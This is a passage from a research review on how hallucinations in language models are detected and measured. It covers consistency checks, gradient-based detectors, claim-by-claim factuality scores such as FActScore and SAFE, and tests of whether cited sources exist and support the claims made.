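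Ganesh and colleagues measure how much a model's choices depend on the prompt in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice on a single question. They set a threshold of 0.8 for self-consistency. With ten prompts, at least nine would have to agree to reach it. They call a wrong answer at or above the threshold a "prompt-agnostic error". They classify any answer below it as random, even if the default prompt produces the correct choice.

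On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, which varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. But their ambiguity was 61% and 31% respectively. Accuracy stayed stable because many changes between prompts cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, the largest models from the six families had an ambiguity of only 17% to 23%, and most errors were prompt-agnostic, which is plausible for a test that targets popular misconceptions.

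Consistency can indicate correctness where wrong answers are mostly guesses, but it fails where they are mostly learnt misconceptions. Ganesh and colleagues tested four hallucination detectors on three benchmarks, averaging each detector's scores for every model and checking whether the averages differed between groups of answers. The averages differed significantly between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, and between correct and incorrect answers in six. None of the detectors significantly separated correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, but three did on Med-HALT. Their conclusion that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness" is therefore too sweeping. The test also used averages from only 16 models, so it shows little about how well a detector ranks individual answers.

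Giving a model documents to read can make some of its answers less stable. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall, but some prompt-agnostic errors became random ones because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different passages.

### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look inside the network for repeated errors, which they call "stubborn". They suspect that models store these errors less robustly than facts. Many training texts support a well-known fact, whereas a stubborn error may come from a few misleading memorised examples. If so, a small disturbance should affect the error more than the fact.

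Their method measures this with the loss, a number that rises as the model finds an answer less probable. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The program computes the gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how the loss for that name would respond to small changes in the parameters of the network's last block.
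3. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes a new gradient, g′.
4. It calculates the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), where ‖g‖ is the length of the first gradient.

If the gradients point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the score is 0. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the score is ‖g‖. A high score marks the answer as a likely hallucination.

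To build a test set of persistent errors and stable facts, the researchers drew five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the questions with highly consistent answers. They used two Llama models and three datasets. Gradient sensitivity had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Gradient sensitivity beat the best alternative by about 0.12 on SQuAD but by no more than 0.03 on the other two datasets. If the answers had agreed completely, semantic entropy's AUROC should have been close to 0.5, so the test set probably included some errors where the answers still varied.

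The method needs access to a model's gradients, which rules out most commercial models, and it works only for answers built around a name or similar item. Liew and colleagues expect false alarms on rare facts, because a model may have memorised those from a few examples too. They consider this caution acceptable in high-stakes uses, but users often need a model for facts few people know.

### Semantic illusions, confabulations and expressed uncertainty

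A consistent reply can also be an admission of doubt rather than a confident falsehood. One of the "ghosts" that Darshan and colleagues list is Llama's response to a question about the religion of St George's Cathedral. Llama replied three times that there were several such cathedrals and that it could not determine the answer.

Kim and colleagues separate such cases by asking the question again under many conditions. They vary the wording without adding hints, the instructions and the sampling settings. If the model answers the original question incorrectly, they assign one of three labels:

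- Semantic illusion: at least one variant draws a correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant draws a correct answer, but the model admits doubt or declines to answer at least once.
- Confabulation: every answer is wrong, and none admits doubt.

Suppose a model names *Bleak House* as Dickens's unfinished novel and is then asked the same question in different words. If any rewording gets the correct answer, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, the error is a semantic illusion. If none does, but the model says at least once that it doesn't know, the error is labelled expressed uncertainty. If the model gives a wrong title every time, the error is a confabulation, even if the titles differ.

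The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues regard a correct answer to any variant as evidence that the model can access the relevant knowledge, and a confabulation as a sign that the knowledge is missing or inaccessible.

Their definition of a persistent error differs from those in the other studies:

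| Study | What changes between answers | When a wrong answer counts as persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random draws | All 16 answers mean the same |
| Darshan and colleagues | Random draws | None of three answers is right and at least two match |
| Liew and colleagues | Random draws | Five answers are highly consistent |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Order of options or examples, or wording | Two random prompts give the same choice with a probability of at least 0.8 |
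| Kim and colleagues | Wording, instructions and sampling settings | No answer is right and none admits doubt |

These criteria can classify the same answer differently. For example, a model may repeat an error in all 16 samples and then answer correctly when the question is reworded. Tan and colleagues would call this a repeated error, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

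Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten paraphrases. They compared the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with those from all 30 they had prepared, and Cohen's kappa reached about 0.8 at ten. This shows that the labels are fairly stable, but they could still misidentify what a model knows. The smaller sets were also drawn from the same 30, which makes agreement easier.

Testing more paraphrases can reduce the number of confabulations but never increase it, because one correct answer reclassifies a confabulation as a semantic illusion and later wrong answers don't change that. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the share of questions for which the model cannot access the knowledge. The rule's weakness is that a single lucky guess is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. In the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered only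 about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%), and Llama 3.1 8B about four (13%).

The researchers used these two models to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the errors twice, first using instructions that only asked for an answer, then adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The methods saw only the original questions. The lower rows of the table give averages for methods that rely on uncertainty.

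| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, first labelling | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, second labelling | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean hallucination score, first labelling | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean hallucination score, second labelling | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, first labelling | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, second labelling | 50% | 36% | 31% |
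| Detected errors corrected, first labelling | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, second labelling | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty and missed these least often. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because they do not count expressions of doubt as hallucinations. They warn that a detector can appear effective by flagging answers that already express doubt. After the second labelling, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, the errors that the model asserts even when invited to abstain.

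The finding is weaker than it first appears. A question is labelled as expressed uncertainty if the model admits uncertainty on even one of its variants. The model's answer to the original wording may still be confident and wrong, and a detector is then right to flag it. This probably applies to most of the questions given that label in the second labelling, because the added instruction had moved them out of the confabulation class. The methods' miss rates also varied widely, with standard deviations between 21 and 34 percentage points, and both models were fairly small.

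The results on correction are clearer. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals, those from hidden states detected confabulations best, and those from the answer's wording did worst. These results suggest that developers should try rephrasing a question before adding outside knowledge. Of the 91 papers in the researchers' audit, 15% concluded that outside knowledge was necessary, and most of those had not tested other phrasings.

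### A theoretical limit

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) ask what a detector can, in principle, learn from examples. They represent the truth as a set K of valid statements and a model as the set G of everything it can output. K is unknown, but it belongs to a known collection of possible sets. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

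The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G. It sees valid statements one at a time, in an order that eventually includes all of them, and after each one it judges whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its judgements are always correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is as hard as identifying K itself from valid examples, a problem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 and that is impossible to solve for many collections of sets. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that if a learner guesses a set that contains all of K and more, no valid example will ever contradict the guess. The paper also traces the remedy, which is to give the learner invalid examples too, to Gold.

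Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and K can be any finite set of them or the full set. The model can output every number, so it hallucinates unless K contains them all. An adversary repeatedly shows the detector the number 1. K may be just {1}, so the detector must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reaches that conclusion again, which it must because K may be {1, 2}. If the adversary keeps adding numbers this way forever, every number appears. K is then the full set and the model never hallucinates, but the detector concludes infinitely often that it does.

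Labelled errors remove this obstacle. Suppose that every possible statement eventually appears, marked as valid or invalid. The detector can output "no hallucination" until an invalid statement in G appears, then switch permanently to "hallucination". Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection with such labels is possible for every collection.

The impossibility result concerns perfect detection in the worst case, so it does not rule out a detector that is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions. It does not apply directly to consistency checks, which use a model's own answers and no independent examples of the truth. But labelled errors have also helped in practice. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the probes that did best on repeated errors were trained on answers marked right or wrong. The theorem does not specify how many such labels a detector needs.

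## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

A consistency check cannot catch a misconception that a model repeats every time, but outside evidence can if it covers the point. Long answers often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very useful. Researchers therefore split the answer into claims, compare each one with Wikipedia or web search results, and report the share that the evidence supports.

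### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes the following about an invented scientist: "Ilse Varnholt is a Danish marine biologist. She was born in Aarhus in 1961 and won the Ahlberg Medal in 1998 for her work on eels. Her books are a joy to read. She lives in Bergen." A checking program goes through this passage in six steps. The program is usually an LLM with separate instructions for each step.

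1. Split. The four sentences yield eight claims. Four come from the second sentence alone: the place of birth, the year of birth, the medal with its date, and the reason for the medal.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "She lives in Bergen" becomes "Ilse Varnholt lives in Bergen", because a search for "she" would find nothing useful.
3. Drop what nobody can check. "Her books are a joy to read" is an opinion, which leaves seven claims.
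4. Retrieve evidence. The program searches for each claim and keeps the most relevant passages.
5. Decide. An LLM compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Aggregate. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

| Claim about Ilse Varnholt | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She is Danish | University page: "Danish marine biologist" | Supported |
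| She is a marine biologist | The same page | Supported |
| She was born in Aarhus | Encyclopedia: "born in Aarhus in 1963" | Supported |
| She was born in 1961 | The same entry | Contradicted |
| She won the Ahlberg Medal in 1998 | List of medal winners | Supported |
| She won it for her work on eels | The same list | Supported |
| She lives in Bergen | Nothing relevant | Not found |

Five of the seven claims are supported, so the biography scores 71%. That score depends on how the answer is split and which claims are counted. If the program had kept the opinion about her books and found no support for it, the score would be 5/8, or 63%. If it had treated "born in Aarhus in 1961" as one claim, the wrong year would have made the whole claim unsupported despite the correct birthplace, and the score would be 4/6, or 67%. Leaving out the claim about Bergen would give 5/6, or 83%. For this reason,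 Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing claim-level scores from programs that split answers differently.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this idea into a standard measure. For an answer y with a list of claims A, and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A and the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it answers. Abstentions don't enter the average, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult requests.

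The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting those assumptions. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of annotators corrected an automatic split of the text into claims, and another group discarded irrelevant claims and checked the rest against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. InstructGPT almost never abstained, while ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. All three did worse on obscure people and on claims late in the text.

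Splitting answers into claims was useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks an LLM whether each claim is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant of this checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but no variant was best for all three. One was off by only 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

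A program's total can also be accurate even if it misjudges individual claims. If it wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances, so its totals were often further from the human totals. The automatic score is therefore better suited to comparing models than to identifying which sentences a reader should distrust.

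### SAFE and F1 at K

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, which covers only some subjects. It uses FActScore's instructions to split an answer into claims, then rewrites vague references and removes claims it considers irrelevant. For each remaining claim, an LLM writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HalluHard*, 2026). After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

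SAFE also introduced a new way to aggregate the verdicts. The share of supported claims is a form of precision, and a model can get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. F1 at K combines precision with recall, which here means progress towards a target number K of supported claims. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

P = S / (S + N), R = min(S / K, 1), F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R),

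and the score is 0 if S is 0. Take an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and set K to 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80 and recall is 40/64 = 0.625, so F1 at K is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70. Once an answer contains K supported claims, further true claims no longer increase its recall.

The choice of K can decide which answer scores higher. With K at 64, a shorter answer with 20 supported claims and no errors has a recall of 0.31 and scores 0.48, well below this answer's 0.70. With K at 20, the shorter answer scores 1.00 and the longer one 0.89. A low K suits readers who want a few reliable facts, and a high K suits those who want a thorough account.

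For each type of task, *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models compared, so a model's score can change when other models are added. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5, but sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than all claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. Two figures are less convenient for ranking models, but they show whether a model improved by making fewer errors or by writing more.

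### How SAFE compares with human annotators

Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Each claim had a cited source. The students judged separately whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the judgements about existence and 92.5% of those about support, and the researchers used their consensus as the standard.

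SAFE agreed with this consensus on 94.0% of judgements about the source but only 81.8% of those about its content. Fan and colleagues' own grader reached 97.0% and 87.9%. On about 120 claims, the difference in the content judgements is roughly seven claims, all from one subject area, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two graders. A plausible explanation for SAFE's errors, though, is that its search tool returns short snippets instead of full pages. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. The newer grader opens web pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds until it judges the evidence sufficient.

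Song and colleagues tested an earlier stage of SAFE, where it extracts claims. For each of 120 texts, three people compared SAFE's list of claims with VeriScore's and chose the one with less uncheckable material. They chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, to save time and money, the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance filter, which might have removed some of the uncheckable claims. They had also found that the filter sometimes discards claims worth checking.

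VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, reading the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns, but it is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims. Checking it requires 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them, which together take about 100 seconds.

### Lost qualifiers

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A program that reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" may find a source that includes the overseas departments and mark a true statement as false. VeriScore avoids this by keeping the qualifiers in the claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail, including the correct population figure.

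TriQua stores the core statement and its qualifiers as linked parts, searches for them together and scores them separately. If only the year were wrong, the sentence about France would get two points out of three. The researchers tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using five LLMs as checkers. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, and its average error was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The improvement was consistent but always less than one point, perhaps because biographies contain few sentences as heavily qualified as the one about France.

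Another solution is to split sentences less often. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies the entities in a sentence and graphs the factual links between them. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks the links one by one, using the full sentence as context, and searches again for any that the evidence doesn't settle. On three test sets, this method had the best average score with each of five groups of underlying models. One of these sets, FastFact-Sent, contains 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers.

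*DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, also judges whole sentences, to avoid errors from splitting them into separate claims. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive, it labels the whole sentence inconclusive. One doubtful detail can therefore outweigh several correct ones, which is the problem FActScore was meant to solve.

Recent models may make few outright errors when they split an answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context. But the answers were mostly straightforward factual texts. Song and colleagues give a harder example. The claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct instead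 of political disagreements can't be split into standalone parts without losing the argument.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. If the biography of Ilse Varnholt also stated that she is a person, has a profession and has won an award, its score would rise from 5/7 (71%) to 8/10 (80%), but the reader would learn nothing new. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write obvious or repetitive text of this kind, and the models easily reached a precision of more than 80%. This matters because developers sometimes train models to maximise such scores.

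The splitting program can cause similar inflation by itself. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a single description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Verifying the last claim also verifies the other three.

Core is a filter that runs between splitting and verification. It gives each claim c the weight

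w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of statements that apply to almost any subject of the kind, such as "this person exists", and P is an estimate of how likely c is to be true given that list. A claim that follows from H has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. A small deduction makes that weight negative, so the program drops the claim. From the rest, it selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another.

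In the Longwood House example, the filter should keep only the claim that the museum is among the best in the world. If a source confirms that it is a Napoleonic museum but does not rank it, the score falls from 2/4 to 0/1. The filter stops the score from being inflated, but it also removes the partial credit, much as VeriScore does when it keeps qualifiers together.

### Missing evidence and shared names

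Many programs count a claim as unsupported if they find no evidence for it. This often does not mean that the claim is false, though readers may take it that way. In the FActScore study, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked the claim as unsupported because Wikipedia's article about Arbore did not mention it, but the article about the newspaper did. Of 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues re-examined, three were annotation errors, typically of this sort. Judging another seven required reading a whole page, often to establish that it did not mention something it should have if the claim were true.

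Web search does not remove the difficulty. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the top search results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

The evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims it did not support. Some of the others were too vague to check, such as a claim about an unnamed "systematic review". For others, the search results confirmed the parts of the claim but not the connection between them. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". This simplifies the score, but readers can tell very little from a result of 55% about how many of the remaining claims are false.

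A claim can also be supported by a source about the wrong person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama 2 model. It combines the 1936 birth date of a swimmer named Dick Hanley with the 1970 death of another Dick Hanley, known from American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the FActScore is 100%, although no such person existed.

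Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks the group against that article alone. A biography of John Hemming that combined three people scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave the models passages that could describe several of those people. Human annotators found that models from the Llama and Tulu families often merged them, and D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. Ambiguous names are rarer in ordinary use, so FActScore's error is probably smaller there.

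### Current benchmarks

Older long-form tests have become too easy for leading models. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, the prompt set released with SAFE, even without web search. LongFact's questions mostly concern subjects that many websites cover.

HalluHard, released in February 2026, is harder. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, the grader samples five claims from each answer and counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. A programming answer counts as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The table shows hallucination rates averaged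 over the four areas.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | Not tested |

These rates measure how often claims are unfaithful to the cited source, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. This partly explains why models of the same generation can have rates close to 1% on LongFact and above 50% here. Harder questions also contribute to the gap. Newer models may have improved on these results.

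In the three areas with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversations, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared afterwards. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Omissions and misleading arrangements

Checking claims one by one cannot reveal what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It reports that she lost her place in the succession and lived with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but omits how she regained her place and became queen. Its precision is still high. Recall against K doesn't fix this, because it counts claims regardless of which ones the reader needs. Ten more facts about Mary's childhood would raise the score as much as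 ten about her accession.

Leaving out a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, so it matters which facts are lost as well as how many. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines discussions among several LLM agents in which some of the original facts get lost. When more facts remained, they were less likely to mislead a reader, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 for ethical cases and −0.31 for news), so the number of remaining facts explains less than a tenth of the variation.

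Emphasis and order can mislead as well. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort factual information to serve a goal, draws on research into "paltering", in which people use true statements to create a false impression. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automated graders detect a misleading order. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary and had an LLM write them up as a continuous story. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and then goes out with John. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

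The shuffled stories contain a false implication about time and cause, which is lost when a program splits them into separate events. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini to verify the separate claims, did no better than chance at distinguishing the shuffled stories from the accurate summaries (AUROC 0.50). The same model did best, at 0.64, when it read each text as a whole, so splitting the text made the grader worse at this task. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events against the source, and it improved on the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. DoveScore needs a source that establishes the order, which a summary always has but an answer to an open question may not.

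## Do the cited sources exist, and do they support the claims?

The programs described so far look for their own evidence. Many chatbots also supply evidence themselves, as references or links beside their claims. Checking the evidence coherence of such an answer takes three tests, in this order:

1. Existence: the source exists, and its author, title and date match the citation.
2. Support: the text of the source supports the claim.
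3. Consistency: the answer's claims and sources do not contradict one another.

The order matters because nobody can compare a claim with a source that does not exist.

### Looking up the source

A program can check whether a cited source exists by searching bibliographic databases for its title. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases. They counted a title as a candidate match if its similarity to a recorded title was at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, then read every candidate to exclude near-matches to other papers. They also checked whether the reference's identifier, such as a DOI, led to the same paper, and compared the journal, year and authors. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

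When a lookup is wrong, it has typically flagged a genuine reference as suspect. Databases omit many genuine sources, and a program may misread a reference when extracting text from a PDF. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong identifiers to untraceable titles.

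| Tool | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references missed (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 |

Even the tool that flagged the fewest genuine references flagged 28% of them. This would be a serious problem in ordinary papers, where invented references are rare. If three references in 1,000 are invented, a tool with HalluCiteChecker's error rates would flag about two of them along with some 280 genuine ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, similarly found that only 30 of its 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

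Lookups also work for quotations. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, for which he had used ChatGPT and Claude. Within a week the *New York Times* asked him about several quotations, and he confirmed that they were AI hallucinations. Searching the named sources for the quoted words would have exposed the problem, but checking only names and titles would not, because the people he quoted are real. The search must check both the source and the exact wording. The book attributed one remark by Meredith Broussard to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, although she had made it in an interview. A search of the whole web might find the interview and accept the quotation. In a quotation from Lee McIntyre, several words were invented and the rest were real, so a similarity threshold suitable for matching titles could accept it.

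### Citation recall and citation precision

Once a source is found, the next test is whether it supports the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two usual measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation contributes if it fully supports its claim by itself. If no single citation does, each one that supports part of the claim contributes, provided that the citations together support all of it.

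Suppose a model writes four claims about an invented bridge and cites five sources, A to E.

| Claim | Source | What the source contains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velmer Bridge opened in 1932 | A | The opening date, 1932 | Full |
| It is longer than the Osk Viaduct | B | The bridge's length, 410 metres | Partial |
| | C | The viaduct's length, 380 metres | Partial |
| Edda Lorne designed it | D | A history of the bridge that names no designer | None |
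| Its repair in 2019 cost £12 million | E | A report of the 2019 repair that gives no cost | Partial |

The citations fully support the first two claims, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Sources A, B and C contribute, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. E doesn't count because the cost in the claim about the repair is unsupported. Crediting all partial support would raise precision to 4/5, or 80%.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates both measures with an entailment model. For recall, the model checks whether all the passages cited for a statement, joined together, entail it. If they do not, every citation for that statement fails on precision. If they do, a citation fails only when its passage does not entail the statement alone and the other passages together still do. This procedure gives the same 50% and 60% on the bridge example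 if the entailment model makes no mistakes.

Partial support is a common source of error. Suppose the model also cites a source F that gives both lengths. B and C then become redundant, and precision falls from 3/5 to 2/6, although the reader now has better evidence. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims, where one citation supports both and another supports only the second. The automated rule counts the second citation as redundant even though it is reasonable. Scoring the two claims separately would solve that case, but not the bridge example, where a single claim needs two facts. Long passages also cause errors, because they can exceed the entailment model's input limit and lose the relevant sentence.

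### Checking for contradictions

For the third test, a program can use an entailment model to check every pair of items for contradictions, including pairs of two claims or two sources. Four claims and five sources make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If the model wrongly labelled 2% of compatible pairs as contradictory, and its errors were independent, about half of consistent answers of this size would receive at least one false alarm.

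Many false alarms come from missing context. For example, one source may give the length of the Velmer Bridge as 410 metres and another as 460 because the second includes the approach ramps. Pairwise checks can also miss contradictions among three or more statements. If an answer states that the bridge is longer than the viaduct, the viaduct longer than a tunnel and the tunnel longer than the bridge, any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Checking larger groups would find such cases but would require many more comparisons.

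### Citations attached afterwards

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. The model may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this "post-rationalization" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the source, which is a stricter standard than requiring the text to support the claim. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

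Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model uses the retrieved passages by changing the facts in them. If the passages state that a bridge opened in 1932, for example, they change the year to 1960 everywhere and ask again. A model that answers 1960 used the passages, and one that still answers 1932 used its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation. The share of answers from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century.

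An entailment model given only the cited passage could not identify which answers came from memory (AUROC 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to language models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That may happen in ordinary use, but here they had removed the original value from every passage, so the citation could not support the answer and the entailment model should have detected this. The result therefore also shows how poorly such a model detects a single changed date.

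In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) change the passages in another way. They copy four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then ask the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. On three datasets based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a dataset of web pages. Three versions of the same model, trained with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly or slightly worse.

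This shows that matching words can lead a model to add a citation, but it does not prove that the model had not used the article about Ledger the first time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced the internal components of Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it adds a citation, and found that they also rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

A passage that supports a claim is still evidence for a reader who opens the source, even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. Post-rationalization matters more to readers who take the citation as a sign that the model consulted the source. It can also hide disagreement, because a model that already has an answer may cite the one passage that agrees and omit others that don't.

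Citations added after an answer is written often fail the ordinary support test too. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then used a separate program to add the best-matching passage to each statement. These answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as answers written from documents (38% against 40%), but their citation recall was only 27%, compared with 74%.

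### Error rates with and without search

Models without web search still invent many references. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They gave them 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference missing, and asked for the full reference. In 55% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four databases. The share was 35% for the five models released in 2026.

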